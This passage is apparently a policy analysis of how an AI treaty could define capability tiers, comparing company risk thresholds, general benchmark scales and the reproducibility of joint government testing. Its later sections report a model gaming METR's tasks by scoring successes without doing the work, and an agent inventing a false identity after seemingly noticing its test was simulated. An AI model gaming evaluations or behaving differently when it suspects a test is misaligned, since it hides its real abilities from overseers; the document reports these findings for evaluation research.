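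The baseline may be the most important difference. OpenAI compares the novice's success with what the tools of 2021 would allow. CB-1 has no stated baseline, and CB-2's example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline year prevents a dangerous model from staying off a treaty's list just because an equally dangerous one is already on the internet. That could happen if the treaty compared each new model with whatever was freely available at the time, as it could under the EU's relative line.

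At the upper level, the two companies describe different events. A model meets Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if a team with millions of dollars could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop and deploy a new weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it makes a biological agent without human intervention. In the second case, the agent can be a known one that governments already regulate. Anthropic's weapons thresholds have no equivalent for this automated production.

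A common definition could read as follows.

> A model belongs in the lower tier if, without its safeguards, it would give people with a basic scientific education and moderate funds a substantial chance of making a known chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 1,000 people. The same people would very probably fail with the tools available in 2021. A model belongs in the upper tier if, without its safeguards, it could replace the leading specialists that a well-funded team of trained scientists would have needed in 2021 to develop and use a new chemical or biological weapon, with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model also belongs in the upper tier if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could produce a biological agent capable of such effects without human help.

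The opening words follow Google DeepMind's approach, and the year comes from OpenAI. Like OpenAI's, the lower tier covers making the weapon but not releasing it, for two reasons. First, listing a model would not ban it, so the treaty can apply at an early stage, much as the chemical schedules include precursors. Second, testers can give volunteers laboratory work with a harmless organism, but the release of a weapon is much harder to imitate. The figure of 1,000 deaths is a placeholder between the two companies' positions, and negotiators would argue about it. The upper tier keeps Anthropic's much higher standard of harm and also applies it to a model working alone, a case taken from OpenAI.

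"Substantial chance" is still vague. The Carnegie Endowment describes an experiment that would settle how much a model helps. One group would try to make and release a weapon with the model's help, and a control group would try without it. Nobody can run that experiment, and trials with harmless substitutes are slow and expensive. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

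The lower tier would also include models from the start. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), says that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. This is not a reason to raise the threshold, since the chemical schedules also listed substances that factories were already making.

### What companies and the EU have already agreed

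At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies of this kind, and METR counts four more that have joined since. Twelve policies have been published, which is a real result for a voluntary promise. The companies also promised to set thresholds, but each chose its own.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brought its members' approaches somewhat closer together. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Each framework has a list of risks, thresholds, assessments of whether a model has reached them, and additional safeguards if it has. The Forum acknowledges that cyber thresholds are hard to set and evaluate.

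Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how they use them. They must always assess four hazards, which are cyberattack, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In METR's template, a developer defines tiers of capability for each hazard, with at least one tier above what its models can already do, and lists the safeguards each tier requires. But METR notes that the Code does not prescribe definitions for the tiers, and METR tells developers they are free to write their own.

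OpenAI's three-tier framework shows what the Code can achieve, because it gives outsiders definitions to compare, with examples, for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI considers better handled by monitoring after release, and OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. According to an introductory statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the Code's safety chapter could be a starting point for global standards. This is fair for the choice of hazards and the form of the tiers, but the definitions still have to be negotiated.

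### Four ways to get one scale

The quickest option is for governments to adopt one developer's text, which that company has at least tried to apply to real models. This would work much better for the weapons thresholds, which make sense outside the company that wrote them, than for the thresholds for automated research. Other companies and their governments would reasonably complain that a competitor had set the rules.

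Drafters could take the strictest text to be safe, but it is unclear which text that is. OpenAI's lower weapons tier covers more models than CB-1 because it requires less harm. But at CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights to about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop theft by states. Drafters could combine the strictest version of each element, but that would produce a definition nobody had used. If any significant help with any step towards any weapon counted, the tier would soon fill up with cheap models, and inspectors would have less time for the dangerous ones.

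A third option is to define levels by shared test tasks. METR's cyber tier, for example, covers models that can solve half of the offensive challenges that take a median expert eight hours, when testers make a serious effort to elicit their abilities. Governments could check that without arguing over what "substantial" means. But Anthropic moved away from preset tests in October 2024 because it had found that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Treaty members would take longer than a company board to approve new tests. Tasks also suit cyberattack better than weapons, because a cyberattack test can be a real break-in on a practice network, while most quick weapons tests consist only of questions.

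The last option requires the least of governments. Each country keeps its own levels, and a table converts between them. This works only if the levels match, and the weapons definitions already don't. A model that could run a laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen without help would be in OpenAI's tier 3, but it would not reach CB-2 on that ability alone, because CB-2 concerns new weapons. A table that treated the two levels as equal would misclassify that model. Conversion also requires a published scale from each country.

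The best choice is probably a common written definition for each hazard, with test tasks as evidence of whether a model meets it. For cyberattack, classification could depend mostly on the tasks. A conversion table could help in the first year or two, when companies would have to declare models they had assessed only under their own policies.

### Can a treaty rely on levels that companies rewrite?

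Developers can change their levels whenever they like. The clearest case is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It also turned the stronger protections Anthropic had planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would not promise to follow alone. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead.

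Anthropic also changed its threshold definitions. Under the old policy, one threshold covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to establish with confidence. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, leaving only a much higher one for AI research. Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in April and July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In May it rewrote the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of the change, notes that Anthropic presented the new wording as a clarification.

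The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid reaching it. Anthropic (2026) gave reasons for the rewrite as a whole, writing that preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company also argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

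Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they at first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But the old pledge already had an escape clause in a footnote, and they would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. They also report that Anthropic made the change partly because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one brought very burdensome duties.

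A treaty would answer part of the objection. No company could change the text alone if the treaty copied the wording of a definition instead of referring to a company's current policy. A treaty would also weaken the competitive argument for dropping commitments, since rivals in member states would have the same duties. Anthropic says its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and countries aligned their standards of evidence.

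But some of the rewrites were corrections. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, applied stricter safeguards to models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had set, did not require those safeguards, and it began using the threshold to trigger further testing instead. If a treaty had copied the 2023 text, its members would have needed a formal amendment to make the same change.

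Fixed wording also would not remove the incentive that Williams and Freund describe. If a country's leading company faced inspections for models above a certain tier, the government would have its own reasons to find that the company's newest model fell just below that tier.

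## One general scale or a separate list for each hazard

If a treaty defines its tiers separately for each hazard, it needs separate tests for each, and tests for weapons in particular are slow and expensive. The treaty could instead use a general scale, which gives each model a single score for overall ability, and list every model above a set score. Such a scale is cheap because developers already run most of the tests it needs. But a model's danger may depend on an ability that barely affects its score.

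### How to build a general scale

The Joint Research Centre, which published the EU study on reach, has also published a method for scoring general ability, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The paper suggests a basket of six public benchmarks and demonstrates the method with four of them on 33 models. The four are MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question; GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour; MATH-level-5, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems; and HumanEval, a programming test.

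The assessor first standardises the scores on each benchmark by subtracting the average over the 33 models and dividing by the spread, so that a benchmark with closely bunched scores counts as much as one with widely scattered scores. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the four standardised scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, all the weights are positive and the sum can serve as a measure of overall ability. In the demonstration, the four benchmarks contributed almost equally to the first component, which accounted for 69 percent of the variation in scores. The next two components accounted for 18 and 6 percent.

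The rearranged formula applies directly to raw scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1. The assessor multiplies each of the four scores by a fixed weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. The table shows the weights and a worked example for an invented model.

| Benchmark | Weight | Invented model's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
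| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Total | | | 7.14 |

A model that is average for the sample scores zero. The threshold for inclusion is the score of a reference model. The demonstration uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scores 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and leave the actual choice to the regulator. They say a more capable model, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, would have been more realistic by July 2025.

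For the invented model, subtracting 5.25 from the total of 7.14 gives 1.89, which is above the line. With these rounded weights, GPT-4o scores 0.98, just below its own line, so a treaty would have to print the weights to more decimal places.

Perfect scores on all four benchmarks give the maximum, 10.15 − 5.25 = 4.90. The scale therefore cannot separate two models with perfect scores, even if one is far more capable. The best model in the sample, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 3.11 in early 2025. Later models are too capable for these benchmarks, which are now useful only as an illustration. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommended revising the benchmarks and the line every six months.

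New benchmarks would not fix another weakness: high and low scores on different benchmarks can offset each other. A model that scored 0.70 on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond but only 0.20 in mathematics and 0.60 in programming would have the second-highest science score in the sample, yet its total would be 0.51, well below the line. It would not even receive a total, because the proposal saves money by testing in steps. In the illustrative version, models that score below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro drop out first, followed by those that score below 40 percent on GPQA-diamond or 45 percent on MATH-level-5. A model with extensive dangerous scientific knowledge could therefore avoid being listed because it is bad at mathematics.

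### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A scale can avoid the ceiling if it joins easy and hard benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this with 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's overview. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the statistical model behind it. They assume that the score of AI model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

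> score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores about 88 percent, and a model two units below it scores about 12 percent.

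A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still go on one scale, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. For instance, an old model might have scores only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, while several models released in between have scores on both.

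Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its capability index, which has no maximum. Epoch AI warns that a score is useful only for comparing models. A diplomat can't learn from a score of 150 what a model could do to a power grid. Ho and colleagues found that their scale closely tracks METR's time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. This gives the scores some meaning, but only in terms of general work.

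The index would also cause a legal problem, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and a model's value can shift slightly when new results come in for other models. A model close to a treaty threshold could therefore join or leave the list without being retested. Treaty members could avoid this by fixing the calculation for a year at a time, but new models would then need scores on benchmarks already in the calculation.

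### A profile of abilities

A treaty could also rate models on several abilities separately without naming any hazard. The Annotated Demand Levels procedure, or ADeLe, has 18 rubrics for rating how much a test question demands of a particular ability or kind of knowledge. A model's level on each rubric is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Together, these levels form a profile that can show, for example, that a model reasons well about numbers but searches badly.

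Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose ADeLe to the EU for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and reduce these to four domains:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and compositional expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

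Burden and colleagues then combine the four results into one measure of generality, which depends heavily on the method used. Suppose a model reaches level 5 in three domains and level 1 in the fourth. The ordinary average is 4. The geometric mean, which multiplies the levels and takes the fourth root, is about 3.3, and the harmonic mean, which penalises low values even more, is 2.5. If the threshold were 3, the model would be above it under the first two methods and below it under the third. They compare such methods and leave the choice of method and threshold to the regulator.

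A rule that penalises a model for weak domains would be a mistake in a weapons treaty, because a model can be dangerous even if it does poorly in some of them. The profile of levels across the four domains is more useful, but none of the domains concerns weapons or cyberattack. Drafters would need evidence of which combinations of levels allow a model to help someone build a pathogen.

### Do models really differ along one dimension?

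A general scale works only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and so far they do. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation among the 96 model configurations with complete scores, some of which are the same model with different reasoning settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure of 75 percent for one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks from the same company.

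Zhu also left out each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average explained 77 percent of the variation in the missing scores, while three factors explained 81 percent. The three factors beat the average slightly with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but did worse than it with methods based on decision trees. If treaty writers cared only about ordinary work, they would lose very little by using a single number.

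However, some of the correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any sample that mixes old and new models will show one strong dimension. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the size of the drop is very uncertain. A general score is therefore better at distinguishing this year's models from those of two years ago than at distinguishing models released in the same month.

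Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a more varied set of benchmarks and finds that the first component captures only about half the variation. Models that score high on the second component tend to do well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and poorly in vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. The second component is only borderline significant, but it fits what Ho and colleagues found when they compared models' actual scores with those their single number predicted. On a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

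Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that the single dimension is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 percent for models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent for those released from September 2024, when developers began to sell models specialised in reasoning. But the later group contains only four models, so the decline could easily be due to chance, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

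*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) challenges the idea of one general scale, using results from 19 tasks and 4,395 models on a public leaderboard. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the shared variation, but Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a proxy for model size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size affect several abilities separately. It produced three main factors, which explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation.

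This evidence against a single scale is weaker than it looks because of another result in the thesis. Kearns also ran a version that allowed for S-shaped curves but left out model size, and he got almost the same split of 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because he changed the curve, and accounting for model size had little effect. His model also predicted missing scores somewhat better than principal component analysis, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

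The number of dimensions thus depends heavily on the analyst's choices, which is awkward for a treaty. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the ECI with separate axes for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution from the other six, which shifted by months or years the estimated dates at which models overtake various groups of people. Governments would find it hard to base inspections on a calculation that can give two different answers.

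Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but the difference could decide whether a general capability threshold works. If the abilities are separate, a developer who wanted to avoid inspection could train a model mainly for cyberattack and keep its overall score low. A treaty could give companies a reason to do this, which they did not have when they built the models behind today's correlations.

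### What a general score leaves out

Even a strong correlation among language models can't be assumed to hold for models outside the sample. Some biology models, which biologists use to design new molecules, work with DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language and may be unable to read an exam question. If an assessor entered zero for each benchmark in the Joint Research Centre's formula, such a model would score −5.25, lower than any of the 33 models in the sample, however dangerous the molecules it designed. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field. EU law has a similar gap, since a specialised biology model would presumably not count as general-purpose.

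A hazard-specific list could include these models, but their entry would need its own wording. The common definition suggested earlier puts a model in the lower weapons tier if it helps people with a basic scientific education, and most people at that level would not know how to use a protein sequence. A better test might be whether the model's designs for harmless molecules work in a laboratory as often as an expert's do. Testers would also have to try the specialised model together with a general one, because a chatbot that can operate the design software might supply the skill the user lacks.

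Cyberattack raises the same issue in a milder form, because the models concerned are tested on the usual benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which draws on many benchmarks that the general index does not use. A model that became unusually good at breaking into networks might therefore gain little on the general index. Epoch AI puts its scores for particular fields on the same scale as the general index, which makes such a model easy to spot. In its own example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as would be expected of a model that scores 160 overall. A large gap between a model's cyber score and its general score would be a good reason to test it further. The better-than-predicted coding results suggest that such gaps occur, since coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills.

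Unlike a cyber index, which still gives only a number, a hazard criterion can describe something the model did. Britain's AI Security Institute has a cyber range, a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In its tests, the best result rose from 3 complete attacks in 10 runs to 6 in 10. A treaty could list any model that completes the attack in at least half of its runs with its safeguards removed. Only the later result would have put a model on the list. Officials can debate whether half is the right proportion without knowing statistics, and the network does not get easier or harder when competitors release better models. Real networks, however, may have people watching for intruders.

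Tests for hazards other than cyberattack are much less developed. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control as being at an early stage. A treaty could name those hazards and still have no good way to decide which models belong under them. A hazard list also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, whereas a general scale would bring in an extremely capable model before anyone had worked out what harm it could do.

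### Using the cheap score to decide who takes the costly tests

The two approaches can work together. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a general benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. Hazard tests such as laboratory trials and practice attacks can cost far more. Governments could therefore run the general tests on every model and the hazard tests only on those that score above a certain threshold.

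Vanschoren proposes a version of this for the EU. All general-purpose models would be tested on a set of capability benchmarks that are cheap to run, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a threshold would then be tested for particular hazards, such as weapons and cyberattack. So would models meant for high-risk fields, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their general score. The EU would then classify models by both general capability and "demonstrated harmful propensities", an approach he calls a dual-trigger framework.

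The proposal does not settle whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. Vanschoren writes that safety benchmarks can identify dangerous models that are not among the strongest, which suggests that meeting one should be enough. But assessors would then have to run the hazard tests on weak models too, which would remove most of the savings in testing. His exception for high-risk fields is a compromise, but it depends on what the developer says the model is for, so a developer who hides a model's purpose could avoid the hazard tests.

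The word "propensities" is also a problem for a treaty. Several of the benchmarks Vanschoren describes measure how a model responds to harmful requests. One of them, AI Luminate, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses would do well on such a test. A treaty that disregarded safeguards, as the leading developers and the European Commission do, would have to replace these benchmarks with tests of what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

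The screening line should be low, because a dangerous model that falls below it goes untested, while a harmless model above it only means that its developer pays for an unnecessary test. In the Joint Research Centre's sample of 33 models, 9 score at least as high as GPT-4o. Lowering the line from GPT-4o's score to zero, the sample average, would send 17 models to the hazard tests and still exempt the other 16.

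A low threshold would have missed DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It scored −2.66, third from the bottom, because it repeatedly hit its text limit before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised the fault and described the table as a mock example. On Krakauer's general scale, which uses similar benchmarks, the same model ties for first. A screen therefore needs a rule for implausible results, such as automatically retesting any model that scores far below its developer's previous model.

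The table shows how four possible designs would apply to some imaginary models if every test worked as intended and no model got an exemption for its field of use.

| Imaginary model | General score only | Hazard tests for every model | General score first, then hazard tests | Either result is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designs proteins but cannot answer questions | Missed | Listed, if the treaty has a suitable test | Missed | Listed, if the treaty has a suitable test |
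| Mediocre overall, trained for cyberattack | Missed | Listed for cyberattack | Missed | Listed for cyberattack |
| Among the best overall, dangerous in a way nobody has tested for | Listed | Missed | Missed | Listed |
| Among the best overall, harmless in every respect | Listed unnecessarily | Not listed | Tested, then not listed | Listed unnecessarily |

Screening first is the cheapest way to use hazard tests, but it misses all three dangerous models in the table. A treaty could partly fix this by requiring governments to declare any model with a very high general score, even if it passes every hazard test. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires declarations from large plants that make no scheduled chemicals. The declaration could be brief, since its purpose is to tell other members that the model exists.

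The treaty could also require hazard tests for models trained on certain data, such as large collections of virus sequences or working attack software, whatever their general score. Training data is a better basis than stated purpose, because a developer can relabel a product more easily than it can hide the training data from an inspector with access to its records. A developer that concealed both the data and the model would still escape, as it would under any of the four designs.

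## Whether two laboratories would get the same result

If a treaty lists any model that completes a practice attack in at least half of its runs, two governments could test the same model and reach different conclusions about whether to list it. A test is repeatable if one laboratory gets the same result again with the same set-up. It is reproducible if another laboratory gets the same result with its own staff and computers. It is valid if the result measures the danger the treaty is meant to control. A biology quiz could give the same score in every laboratory and still be a poor guide to whether a model would help anyone make a weapon.

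A government that dislikes a finding will ask its own laboratory to check it, so reproducibility matters most in a dispute. A few governments have begun to study reproducibility together.

### Three joint exercises

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US belong to a network of government AI institutes founded in November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none after the third.

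| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore; US alone for the 14 languages | Prompts, limits on answer length, software that reads the answers |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks for Mistral Large | Singapore, with re-runs by Australia in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese; UK for hacking | Language, computing environment |
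| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, Australia and the EU AI Office for hacking | Randomness, budget, attempts, prompts, tools |

The exercises tested reproducibility less than the number of members suggests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while no run by Kenya or Canada is documented in any of the three. In February 2025, a second laboratory tested only two of the ten languages. The US took no part in the third exercise, although the testers used an American implementation of one of the hacking benchmarks. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that the third exercise mainly aimed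 to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

The tests of harmful requests, fraud and leaks mostly scored whether models behaved safely, which a capability tier would ignore. Only the hacking tests and the three tests of November 2024 measured ability. But the reasons testers disagreed apply more widely.

### Settings and prompts

In the November 2024 exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same primary-school mathematics problems. The American and Singaporean teams also showed it the same eight worked examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that Singapore first recorded a score of 89.9 percent, the US 96.4 and the UK 94.8. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to how long they let the model's answers run and how their software picked the final answer out of the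 text. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

These institutes were friendly, their test had one right answer per question, and they had agreed to show each other everything. Rival governments arguing over a weapons test might not agree to that. Without the code and transcripts, Singapore's low score would have looked like a genuine finding.

The gap was wider on the reading-comprehension test, and debugging could not close it because nobody had made a mistake. The UK got 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7, on a measure that combines how much of a model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The American team had put more effort into elicitation, telling the model to reason step by step and spending extra time writing detailed instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. If a tier had started at 80, only the American result would have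 put the model on the list.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on prompts before they started the hacking tests in February 2025. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved the teams time reconciling their results.

### The harness

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. It can affect the score more than the prompt does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games with unfamiliar rules that the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with a second harness, for about $19,000.

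With the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it selects. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders cannot read. It compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when testers set its reasoning effort to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning effort with the standard harness.

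OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but each measures the model and harness together. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent figure. Many outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness, and TNW admits that it printed the comparison too. Treaty members could easily make the same mistake if each tested its own models with its own harness and they then compared the scores.

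If the harness that produces a model's highest score depends on a feature that the developer runs and outsiders can't inspect, a laboratory in another country may need the developer's help to reproduce that score.

### Scoring rules

Two laboratories can watch a model do exactly the same things and still give it different scores. The clearest case is METR's time horizon, the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

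GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks by scoring successes without doing the work. METR (2026) calculated its horizon under three rules.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

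The second interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. If a tier began at a 40-hour working week, Sol's central estimate would fall below the threshold under the standard method and above it under the other two. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers none of its three figures robust, and it also used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge the model.

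A treaty could set one rule for everybody, which would make the results comparable but could still put Sol in the wrong tier. Closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks would be better. Testers should also report the cheating separately, because breaking into the scoring software is evidence of a model's hacking ability, even if the original task was meant to measure something else.

Free-text answers add another source of disagreement because testers often use a second AI model to grade them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the February 2025 exercise, the automated grader's grades differed from those of human graders on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. The most common reason was that an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful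 content, and the automated grader often passed it.

The disagreement was greater when the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks instead of just answering. For the July 2025 exercise, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement of 15 to 36 percent for one automated grader and 23 to 41 percent for another, depending on the language. Both graders were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin.

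Human graders also disagreed about whether the same record showed harm, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The right answer can also depend on the country. Vij and colleagues include a prompt meant to test misuse of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* that no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Weapons questions depend less on local law, but graders would still have to agree on how much help a partly correct answer gives.

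### Faulty tasks

Bugs in the practice computers may have lowered the models' scores in the July 2025 hacking tests. Models met bugs such as missing or incorrect files on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, according to *International joint testing exercise* by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The tasks could still be solved by another route, which a more capable model would probably have found.

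The fraud and leakage tests used simulated tools. One imitated the search function of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, but did not accept a common command that works on the real site. Agents kept using the real site's conventions. A model could lose marks on such a task because it had learned how the real site works.

Reproducing a test doesn't expose faults like these, because laboratories that use the same broken task will all get the same wrong score. Somebody has to read the transcripts of failed runs and check that success was possible. A model can also behave differently in an artificial environment. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that invented a false identity for an official application while remarking that such simulations should be used responsibly, so it had apparently noticed that its actions weren't real.

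### Budget and number of attempts

A model's budget in a test is usually a limit on tokens, the words and parts of words that it reads and writes. In the July 2025 hacking tests, the institutes ran two models, Model E and Model F, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and then with 5 million. The results for the higher limit leave out Model F on the harder of the two benchmarks. The institutes also estimated scores for smaller budgets from the same runs, counting an attempt as a success only if it had originally succeeded without using more tokens than the smaller budget allowed.

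Doubling the token budget brought almost no extra successes, and Seah and colleagues estimated that returns began to diminish below 1 million tokens. On the harder of the two benchmarks, Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts. It mostly used them on unproductive approaches, although running out made it look as if it needed a bigger budget.

Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect either. These were weak models on tasks that were often beyond them, and the changes were small, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Astra's 37-point gap. UK AISI warns that a low token limit could hide the ability of more capable models. It advises testers to first find the token count at which a comparable model stops improving, then set the limit above that.

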